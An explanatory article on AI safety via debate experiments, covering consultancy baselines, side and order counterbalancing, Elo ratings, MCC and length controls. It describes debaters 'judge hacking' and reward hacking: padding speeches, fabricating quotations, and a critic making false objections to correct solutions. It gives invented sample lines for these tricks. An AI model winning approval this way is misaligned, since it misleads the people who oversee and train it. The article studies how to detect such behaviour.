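# Bias controls in AI debate experiments: does winning reflect substance?

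## What a debate experiment tests

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Two systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the debater that persuades the judge earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a training method. Over many debates, the reward would shape which answers a system learns to give, and the trained system could then answer without a debate. Researchers have since run debates with human and AI participants to see whether the judge reaches the right answer. They also have reason to ask why the winner won, because a judge can be swayed by the length of a speech as well as by its evidence.

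### The game and its premise

The debate proposal addresses a limit on what people can teach AI systems through feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognize a good result in others that they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the criticism of that criticism. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle.

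In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge follows just this one line of objection and reply to its end, without surveying every destination.

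An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, suggests which questions debate could settle. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm H. With a single adviser who supplies a supporting argument x for a question q, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", the class called NP. With an added opponent who picks a reply y, H can settle harder questions, of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect play can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The theorem assumes flawless players and a judge that makes no mistake on the last small step, and "AI Safety via Debate" presents it only as an analogy.

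With real judges, the method depends on what the paper calls its central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who makes a false claim gives the opponent an easy win, and training pushes both debaters towards the truth. Irving and colleagues say the claim has to be tested in each setting, and they list reasons to doubt it, including that people may believe whatever they already wanted to believe. In their own experiment, an honest player and a lying player took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen this way, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels. But the players could not lie about a pixel, and a pixel has no length or tone, so the experiment left out most of what can go wrong in prose.

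### A debate about a hidden passage

Testing debate properly requires debaters who are more capable than the judge, and in 2018 these were scarce. Irving and colleagues suggested letting the debaters see something that the judge cannot as a substitute. The usual form is now the hidden-passage task, which uses QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Both debaters can read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge sees only a question about the story and two candidate answers, one of them correct. The researchers randomly assign each debater an answer to defend. The judge starts by giving a probability for each answer, nearly always close to even because the judge hasn't read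 the story. The debaters then write their opening statements simultaneously, without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. Each debater can write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software checks against the story and highlights for the judge. In each round, the judge can ask questions, updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see, and decides whether to continue.

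A debater scores log₂ p, where p is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge stops at 70% for A's answer and 30% for B's, A scores about −0.51 and B about −1.74, whichever answer is correct. Only the judge's score depends directly on which answer is correct. It is log₂ of the final probability the judge placed on that answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) moved the task to language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters speak simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech, and the judge reads the finished transcript and picks an answer. To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of a speech (up to 16 here) and a second model keeps the one it predicts the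 judge will like most. The central claim held up fairly well on these stories, since the same model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer than when it defended the wrong one.

### A debate about a mathematics problem

In a proposer-critic debate, one side offers a solution and the other comments on it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this format at Google DeepMind to train a model on competition-style mathematics. One model played both roles, which is known as self-play. They call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob.

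In an invented example, Alice is asked how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. She reasons in private, then writes a visible solution that subtracts the 333 multiples of 3 and the 199 multiples of 5 from 999 to get 467. Bob sees the problem and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique within a limit of at most 150 words. A good critique would point out that the solution subtracts the 66 multiples of 15 twice, so the correct answer is 533. The judge, a smaller model that does not learn during training, reads the problem, the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sample this verdict eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In general, Alice receives r, her share of the votes, and Bob receives 1 − r, apart from penalties for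 bad formatting or exceeding the word limit. In a longer variant, Alice writes a rebuttal before the vote.

Here the judge can see the whole problem, so Bob can only point the judge to a step that the judge could in principle check alone. In the reading task, a debater supplies facts that the judge lacks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate on QuALITY weakens once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence and not from better checking. A good result on hidden passages is therefore weaker evidence that debate works on mathematics than it might seem.

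The formats also differ in whether anyone has to defend a false answer. In the original game nobody does, since both debaters may choose the same answer. The hidden-passage experiments force one debater to argue for the wrong answer. In the DeepMind format, Bob gets more reward only when Alice loses votes, so when her solution is correct, he can increase his reward only by making a convincing false objection. The researchers tried instructing Bob to confirm correct solutions, but this did not change his reward. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree with the proposer, and both can win or lose.

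### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who does well after a debate might have done as well after hearing one adviser. To test this, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which one consultant argues to the judge unopposed. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and doubled the length limits so that the judge got as much text per round as in a debate. The main remaining difference between the two setups is the lack of an opponent in consultancy.

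They chose this design as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours whatever they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Consultancy also resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultant.

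Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies when humans argued, but found no difference when GPT-4 argued. In Khan and colleagues' study, where the models argued more skilfully, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and AI judges in 76% and 54%. The newest comparison relies on the judges' ignorance of the subject instead of hiding a passage from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on obscure scientific and technological developments before and after they read an exchange. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after. The results for AI judges were less clear. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates and Claude Sonnet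 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

The comparison between debate and consultancy may not be fair. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a worse adviser than most models would be if they chose their own answers, which makes debate look better by comparison. In open consultancy, the model does choose its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that on reading tasks, open consultancy beat the matching form of debate on judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. But judges of open consultancy did badly when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer, and debate helped them most in those cases. In another baseline, double consultancy, the judge sees speeches for both answers from consultants who never reply to each other. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates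 with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the gap between double consultancy and debate measures what refutation adds. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that judge accuracy measures different things in debate and in consultancy.

### Winning without the better case

In all these formats the judge's verdict determines the debater's reward, so debaters are rewarded for anything that moves the verdict, whether or not it bears on the question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic tension in debate. The DeepMind team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, hypothesises that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. Researchers use the term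 "judge hacking" for cases where a debater wins more often by exploiting the judge's errors and verdicts become less accurate as a result.

Suppose the hidden story has a captain who turns his ship around, and a debater must argue that he was short of fuel. The debater might use length: "He turns back for want of fuel, and fuel, as anyone who has followed this long voyage will appreciate, is the very thing without which no ship can go on, which is why its absence explains his turning back." The sentence has nearly forty words and offers no evidence. The debater might also fabricate a quotation, such as "The captain himself tells the crew, 'We haven't the fuel to go on,'" when the story has no such line. Or the debater might concede a fact that undermines the claim, then repeat the claim without addressing the problem: "My opponent is right that the tanks were full that morning, but lack of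 fuel remains the only explanation for his decision."

The opponent is supposed to guard against these tricks. An opponent who has read the story can point out that the quotation is false or that the concession defeats the debater's own case. This works only if the opponent notices the problem and the judge gives the objection weight, and the opponent can use the same tricks. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges favoured longer arguments (verbosity bias) and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

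A debater wins on substance when the verdict depends on evidence or reasoning that bears on the answer. An experimenter can test this by changing the transcript. If Bob's critique loses its sentence about the multiples of 15 and keeps only the complaint that the solution is badly flawed, a judge who had relied on that sentence should become less inclined to reject 467. If the critique keeps the sentence but becomes shorter, blunter or differently labelled, the verdict should not change. In practice, few edits separate substance from presentation this neatly. Shortening an argument can remove a step that the judge needed, and Kenton and colleagues report this problem with their own word limits.

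A debater can win on substance while defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The judges in those cases may have weighed the arguments and evidence presented to them sensibly and still chosen wrongly.

### Why the answers have to be known

Debate is for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Without an answer key, an experimenter can count how often each debater wins but cannot tell whether the judge was persuaded of something true. Researchers therefore test debate on questions that someone other than the judge can already answer. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes this approach, called sandwiching, in which AI debaters help a judge who knows less than an expert, and the experimenter checks whether the judge reaches the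 expert's level. If so, that is some evidence that an expert with the same help could exceed that level. Kenton and colleagues kept their answer key out of debate training and used it only to measure the results, because anyone with such a key for a real task would train on it directly.

The judge must not know the answer in advance. Fictional stories help with that, and Khan and colleagues also tested judges on the questions without showing them any arguments. The AI judges scored 48% and the human judges 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before the debate began.

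Tasks with answer keys tend to be well defined, and findings from them may not carry over to more open-ended work such as designing experiments. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their own results carry over to such work. An answer key also doesn't show whether a debater won on substance. A judge who simply prefers the longer speech will be right whenever the debater with the correct answer writes more, and those verdicts will be counted as successes.

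## Separating a debater's skill from the correct answer's advantage

A debater can win because it argues well, because it had the easier side, or because the judge favoured whichever answer came first. To tell these apart, experimenters use counterbalancing, which means running the same question several times, changing one feature of the setup each time, and averaging the verdicts. This makes the comparison between two debaters fair, but it can't show that the better debater leads the judge to the truth, so experimenters also have to check the judge's verdicts against the answer key.

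### Swapping sides, labels and speaking order

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether model X argues better than model Y, and has them debate why the captain turned his ship around. If X always defends the correct answer, it will probably win more often, and the experimenter can't tell how much of its lead comes from the answer. So the experimenter runs one debate in which X defends the correct answer and another in which Y does, with both models writing new speeches for the second. X's win rate is its average over the two debates. Anything that makes one answer easier to defend, including the fact that it is true, now helps each model once.

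A judge that can't decide may default to whichever answer is labelled A. The experimenter therefore shows the judge the same finished transcript twice, with the correct answer labelled A in one copy and B in the other. In the version that Khan and colleagues used, whoever defends answer A also appears first in every round, so swapping the labels also swaps the order of the speeches. Averaging the two verdicts balances the effects of label and order, but doesn't show which of them influenced the judge.

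Speaking order matters when debaters take turns, because the second speaker can reply to a speech that the first can no longer change, and also speaks last. Swapping the order means running new debates, since what a debater writes depends on what it has just read. Many experimenters avoid the problem by having both sides write simultaneously. Carro and colleagues did so because earlier work had found that judges favoured the second speaker, although *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns. Simultaneous speeches still appear on the page in some order, so the label swap is still necessary. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about Covid-19 and climate change, whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge more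 than it affected the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

Each question and pair of debaters gets four verdicts in simultaneous debate (two sides times two label arrangements) and eight in sequential debate.

Some biases survive all of these swaps because they favor the same debater in every version. If X writes longer speeches and the judge prefers length, X gains each time, and the gain is still in the average, where it looks like skill. The same happens when a judge prefers text from its own family of models. The Google DeepMind paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggests this bias may explain why two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than expected from its general ability.

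Other biases cancel between the debaters but still make the judge less accurate. For example, a judge might pick whichever answer is labelled A on 30% of transcripts and be right nine times in ten on the rest. It would be right 93% of the time (63 plus 30) when the correct answer is labelled A and 63% of the time when it is labelled B, for an average of 78%. Neither debater gains from this habit, and 78% accurately describes the judge, but the judge would have scored 90% without it. The average alone doesn't reveal that loss, so the experimenter has to count how often the judge's two verdicts on the same transcript, one for each labelling, contradict each other. Here that would be at least 30% of the time.

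Khan and colleagues examined cases where swapping the answers' positions changed a judge's verdict. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was about the same as the human judges'. The researchers had expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to undecided in these cases. Its confidence was lower on average, but it sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident.

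They recommend judging every transcript in both orders. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* instead concludes that placing the correct answer at random is enough, because using both orders left mean accuracy unchanged and slightly reduced the variance. A footnote in that paper probably explains much of the disagreement. According to the footnote, which cites private communication, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order. The imaginary judge above would score 93% in that arrangement. With random placement it would score 78% on average, the same as with both orders, but with more noise.

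So random placement is enough for an unbiased accuracy figure. Identifying which verdicts depended on position requires judging the same transcript in both orders, which the DeepMind team couldn't do because they generated new debates for the reversed order. They did find that their judges often preferred one position, more so in debate than in the other formats, and that using both orders didn't change this preference.

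Researchers can also balance the judges' starting opinions. Carro and colleagues arranged their groups so that about half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with an incorrect one. They could then count how often a debate corrected a mistaken judge and how often it misled one who had been right.

### Why a higher win rate proves little

A hypothetical debater meets the same opponent on many questions and defends the correct answer half the time. It wins 80% of debates when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Researchers then optimise it to persuade the judge, and its win rates rise to 85% and 60%.

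| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wins when defending the correct answer | 80% | 85% |
| Wins when defending the wrong answer | 40% | 60% |
| Win rate | 60% | 72.5% |
| Correct-side advantage | 40 points | 25 points |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 62.5% |

The win rate is the average of the first two rows. For judge accuracy, a win on the wrong side counts as an error. Before optimisation, the judge is right in 80% of the debates where this debater has the correct answer and 60% of those where the opponent has it, an average of 70%. After optimisation, the figures are 85% and 40%, an average of 62.5%. The debater has improved on both sides, but more when defending the wrong answer.

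In general, if c is the win rate on the correct side and w the win rate on the wrong side, then

win rate = (c + w) / 2

judge accuracy = 1/2 + (c − w) / 2

The win rate depends on the sum of the debater's win rates on the correct and wrong sides, and accuracy depends on their difference, so a change in one is very little evidence of a change in the other. The same rise to 72.5% could have come from winning 95% of debates on the correct side and 50% on the wrong side, and accuracy would then also have risen to 72.5%. At a win rate of 72.5%, accuracy can be anywhere between 22.5% and 77.5%. If a debater wins every time, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%, because the debater also wins every debate on the wrong side.

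When two copies of one model debate each other and take each side equally often, the model's win rate is 50% however good or bad the judge is. Khan and colleagues therefore measure persuasiveness in cross-play, where different debaters meet, and judge accuracy in self-play, where the debaters are equally skilled. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a later study on the same reading task, uses the same two measures.

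Cross-play can also show whether debaters are improving during training. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, a steady win rate between Alice and Bob could mean that neither was learning or that both were learning at the same pace, so the researchers had each play slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Later versions of Alice won more often against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob's improvement against a fixed Alice was visible for roughly the first quarter. These matches show that both players were getting better at winning, but not what they had learned to do.

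### Rating debaters on one scale

With many debaters, a table of pairwise win rates becomes hard to read, and running every possible match is expensive. Researchers instead give each debater a single number, the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If debaters 1 and 2 have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted win rate of debater 1, averaged over both sides, is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Under the Elo formula, two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A debater with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance, and one with a 400-point lead has odds of ten to one in their favor. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. The Bradley-Terry model gives each debater a positive strength s, and debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Setting s = 10^(E/400), where E is the debater's Elo rating, gives the Elo formula.

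Khan and colleagues choose the ratings that minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed win rates. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set one debater, an unoptimised Claude 2.1, to zero. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* uses a likelihood-based fit, which its researchers found works better with few games. It also divides rating differences by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point gap means a smaller difference in win rate, and ratings aren't comparable across the two papers.

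A single rating still combines a model's skill at defending correct answers with its skill at defending wrong ones. To separate them, the experimenter treats each model as two players, one for each side, and rates both. In the invented example, the optimised debater's overall rating rises by about 98 points relative to its unchanged opponent. Its correct-side rating rises by 61 points and its wrong-side rating by 141. Someone who saw only the overall rating would call this a clear success and miss that the correct side's advantage has shrunk by 80 points.

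Khan and colleagues are interested in the overall rating because it needs only verdicts, while the split ratings require an answer key. If the overall rating reliably rises and falls with judge accuracy, researchers could use persuasiveness to guide improvements to debaters on questions that nobody can answer.

The split also attributes to truth any other advantage that correct answers have in a particular set of questions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that agents may argue some positions more effectively than others, regardless of which are true. If the wrong answers in a dataset are harder to defend for some unrelated reason, the ratings will still show an advantage for the correct side.

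### The tournament on hidden passages

Khan and colleagues ran the experiment that made these measures standard. They chose questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, but that fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds to look at the story had. They used the answer that readers had named as the most tempting alternative as the wrong answer. The debaters were versions of four language models. Some used best-of-N sampling, and others revised a draft in response to criticism.

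Accuracy with the full story available gives a reference point for the results of debate, consultancy and unaided answers.

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | about 89% |

The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions across debate and consultancy. The last human figure comes from the original testing of the dataset and is probably a little low for the stricter selection of questions used here. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the AI judge's accuracy when guessing and its accuracy when it could read the story. Letting human judges question the debaters during the debate did not change the judges' accuracy.

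To rate debaters' skill, the researchers ran a tournament of 20 debaters on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each debater faced four opponents of similar standing and defended both answers. The researchers then ran self-play debates on 400 different questions to measure judge accuracy. Models with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when defending the correct answer, and judges were more accurate in their self-play debates. This accuracy trend also appeared with two other AI judges. In consultancy, by contrast, judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Optimisation had helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers.

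This is the best evidence that persuading a judge and informing one can go together, but it supports a narrower claim than "optimising for persuasion makes debate more truthful". The best predictor of a debater's rating was the underlying model. GPT-4-Turbo reads a long story better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it probably finds better evidence, which alone could make it more persuasive and the verdicts more accurate. Best-of-N sampling is a better test because it keeps the model the same and changes only the selection of speeches. Accuracy also rose with N, though the gains in skill levelled off after 16 samples. But picking the most appealing of 16 speeches optimises for persuasion much less strongly than training does, and a debater can select only from speeches it would have written anyway.

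In a smaller test with human judges, Khan and colleagues compared the main study's GPT-4-Turbo debater, rated 141, with two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. Human accuracy was lower with both weaker debaters, as expected from their ratings, but the two gave very similar results despite the 139 points between them. The researchers take this as a sign that people and AI judges differ in what persuades them, so a rating from AI judges is only a rough guide to how a debater will do with people.

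The correct side's advantage may also come partly from how the models were trained. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lies are inherently harder to defend, but developers had already trained these models to be honest, and the models sometimes gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer. If a model always gave up on the wrong side, the correct side would win every debate, and the judge would be 100% accurate without weighing any evidence. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use debaters' ratings, not judge accuracy, to guide improvements, since conceding on the wrong side lowers a debater's rating but raises judge accuracy.

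A model's beliefs may matter as well as its honesty training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when defending positions they already held. The paper presents this as support for the central claim, but the result may reflect an advantage for sincere belief rather than for truth. On QuALITY, the two look the same because a debater that has read the story usually believes the correct answer. When a capable model is sincerely mistaken, an advantage for belief would help the wrong side. The same paper found that models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when defending positions they disagreed with, so the better arguments were not always the more persuasive ones.

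### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues tried debate without a hidden text before settling on the reading task. On nine of ten question sets, debate with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge did worse than simpler ways of using the same model. The exception was TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that often draw common misconceptions from people and models. Debates between GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either.

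*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* made this the main question. The researchers used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, as on QuALITY. In five others, including school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, everyone had the same text, and in the last everyone also saw an image. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The researchers compared each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered without one.

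Where the judge lacked an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. No judge did as well after a debate as it did after reading the article itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than when it answered directly.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1).
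- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

Debate beat consultancy almost everywhere, but direct answering is harder to beat and arguably the more relevant comparison, because there is little reason to hold a debate if the judge does better without it.

The relation between skill and accuracy was also weaker. All five debaters in the rating experiment had higher ratings when arguing for the correct side, which again supports the central claim. On tasks with a hidden article, stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On the other text tasks, the debaters' ratings were close together, accuracy hardly varied with them, and the correct-side advantage did not clearly grow with skill. The researchers suggest that a judge who can work on the problem alone relies less on the debaters. Their best-of-N result also differed, in that choosing the best of four speeches raised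 the debater's rating but did not significantly improve accuracy.

These ratings are limited because they come from opening speeches alone, in which no debater answered an opponent. They measure how persuasive a model is before it is challenged, whereas the case for debate rests on what happens afterward. Khan and colleagues' three-round debates included replies, but on QuALITY their AI judges performed best after one or two rounds. The DeepMind team also found no significant benefit from three rounds over one.

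Later work has begun to explain the mixed results. Elasky and colleagues used code and logic tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. They found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In two model pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and debate made no difference. Debaters are guaranteed an advantage of this kind when they can read an article that the judge can't. Otherwise, the experimenter has to check that the advantage exists. A rating isn't enough to show this, because a critic can be persuasive enough to sway the judge without knowing any more about the answer.

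### Scoring the judge when solutions are not half right and half wrong

In proposer-critic debates, the experimenter can't balance how often each side is right. The proposer defends whatever solution it wrote, and the share of correct solutions depends on its ability and changes as it trains. This makes plain accuracy a poor measure of the judge. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution is right 95% of the time.

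Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are correct solutions that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are correct solutions that it rejects. False positives (FP) are wrong solutions that it accepts, and true negatives (TN) are wrong solutions that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

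This is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, the verdict and the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. Macro-F1, which some studies use, also gives weight to both correct and wrong solutions.

In an invented example, a proposer writes 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions. The judge at first accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The proposer then learns a more persuasive style without getting any more solutions right, and the judge accepts 68 of the correct ones and 25 of the wrong ones.

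| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (TP) | 65 | 68 |
| Correct solutions rejected (FN) | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (FP) | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (TN) | 20 | 5 |
| Total accepted | 75 | 93 |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 73% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Before the change, MCC is (65 × 20 − 10 × 5) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25), or 1,250 / 1,984, about 0.63. Afterwards it is (68 × 5 − 25 × 2) / √(93 × 70 × 30 × 7), or 290 / 1,169, about 0.25. The proposer's reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93. Judge accuracy after the change is 73%, only three percentage points higher than if the judge had accepted all 100 solutions.

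MCC also falls when the critic exploits the judge. Suppose Bob's objections make the judge so cautious that it accepts only 40 of the 70 correct solutions and 3 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge now accepts fewer wrong solutions than it did at the start, but MCC drops from 0.63 to 0.44 because the judge rejects so many correct ones. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC partly because it falls whichever debater exploits the judge, and they define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

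That definition can produce false alarms, because the mix of correct and wrong solutions affects MCC, though less than it affects accuracy. Suppose the proposer improves honestly, so that 90 of its 100 solutions are correct, while the judge accepts the same proportions of correct and wrong solutions as it did at the start. MCC falls from 0.63 to about 0.53, although the judge is no easier to fool. Reporting the two acceptance rates alongside MCC distinguishes honest improvement from hacking. The judge's acceptance of wrong solutions rises from 33% to 83% in the hacked case but stays at 33% under honest improvement. Honest improvement doesn't explain the result in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, in which Alice trained without a critic, because MCC kept falling after the share of correct solutions had peaked and begun to decline.

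## Controlling for length and style

Swapping sides doesn't remove the advantage a debater gains from longer or more impressive speeches. Researchers have instead tried limiting how much each debater can write, estimating afterwards how much length affected the verdicts, and rewriting one side's speeches to see whether the verdicts change. Most of this work concerns verbosity bias, which is a preference for longer speeches regardless of what the extra words add. This bias is hard to establish because a program can't easily tell which words gave the judge a good reason to change its verdict.

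### Word limits

Khan and colleagues tried to improve their debaters by having them revise speeches in response to criticism. The revised speeches won more often, but many were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge just preferred longer speeches.

Researchers tested the effect of speech length in a small tournament on 291 questions about hidden stories. The six players were versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per speech. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters' Elo ratings rose clearly with the word count. The researchers concluded that the judge had a verbosity bias, and reported that it favored longer arguments even when they were of lower quality.

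The ratings alone don't establish that judges are biased toward longer speeches. A 300-word speech has room for quotations that a 100-word speech must leave out, and an unbiased judge might also side with the debater who presented more evidence. Separate ratings for the correct and wrong sides would be more informative. If longer speeches helped debaters mainly when they defended wrong answers, the extra words were probably misleading the judge.

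A word limit helps in either case, because neither debater can gain much from length if both write about the same amount. Enforcing one took some work because the models wrote more or less than the prompt asked for, and Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words. Khan and colleagues therefore asked debaters for 100 words and accepted anything between 70 and 150.

They enforced this range by rejection sampling. They generated three speeches for every one they needed, so a best-of-16 debater produced 48 candidates, and the program discarded those outside the range before a second model picked the most persuasive. If fewer than 16 remained, the program filled the gap with rejected speeches, cutting the overlong ones at the limit. When a cut fell inside a quotation, the program closed the quotation so that the software could still check it against the story. Consultants were allowed twice as many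 words per speech, with a target of 200 and a maximum of 300, so a three-round transcript contained at most 900 words in either format.

The researchers also cut off speeches at the phrase "In summary", since what followed added little. They limited the criticism of each draft to 150 words and two bullet points, because debaters who received five points tried to include them all and exceeded their word limit.

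The permitted range still allows one debater to write 450 words over three rounds while the other writes 210. Best-of-N sampling might push speeches towards the upper end, since the same model chose among the candidates and judged the debates, so any bias towards length would affect both steps. A narrower range would reduce this problem but force the program to reject or cut more speeches. Experimenters can also report each debater's average length next to its win rate, so that readers can see how much the lengths still differ.

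People may be less sensitive to length than the AI judge was. In a preliminary experiment, Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates with speeches of either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words. Human accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92% across all their preliminary and main experiments with GPT-4 debaters, so roughly tripling the length cannot have changed it much. However, of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, 56% said that longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference.

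Another preliminary experiment introduced the doubled length allowance for consultants, to check whether debate had won only because two debaters together write more than a single consultant does. Debate still outperformed consultancy.

### Adjusting the win rate for length

Length limits have to be set before the debates begin, but for text that already exists, researchers can estimate how much length contributed to the verdicts and subtract it. The best-known method comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. These are not debates, because the answers don't reply to each other, but the judge similarly chooses between two texts. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

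They fit a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that m wins is

P(m wins) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh((Lₘ − L_b) / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

The function logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The formula has three parts:

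- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in general quality between the two models.
- The middle part is the effect of length. Lₘ and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly the verdict varies with length. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ_b allows the two models to differ in how much difficulty affects them.

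After fitting the formula to the judge's actual verdicts, the researchers set the length part to zero and average the remaining probabilities over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average over x of logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 70% into 30%.

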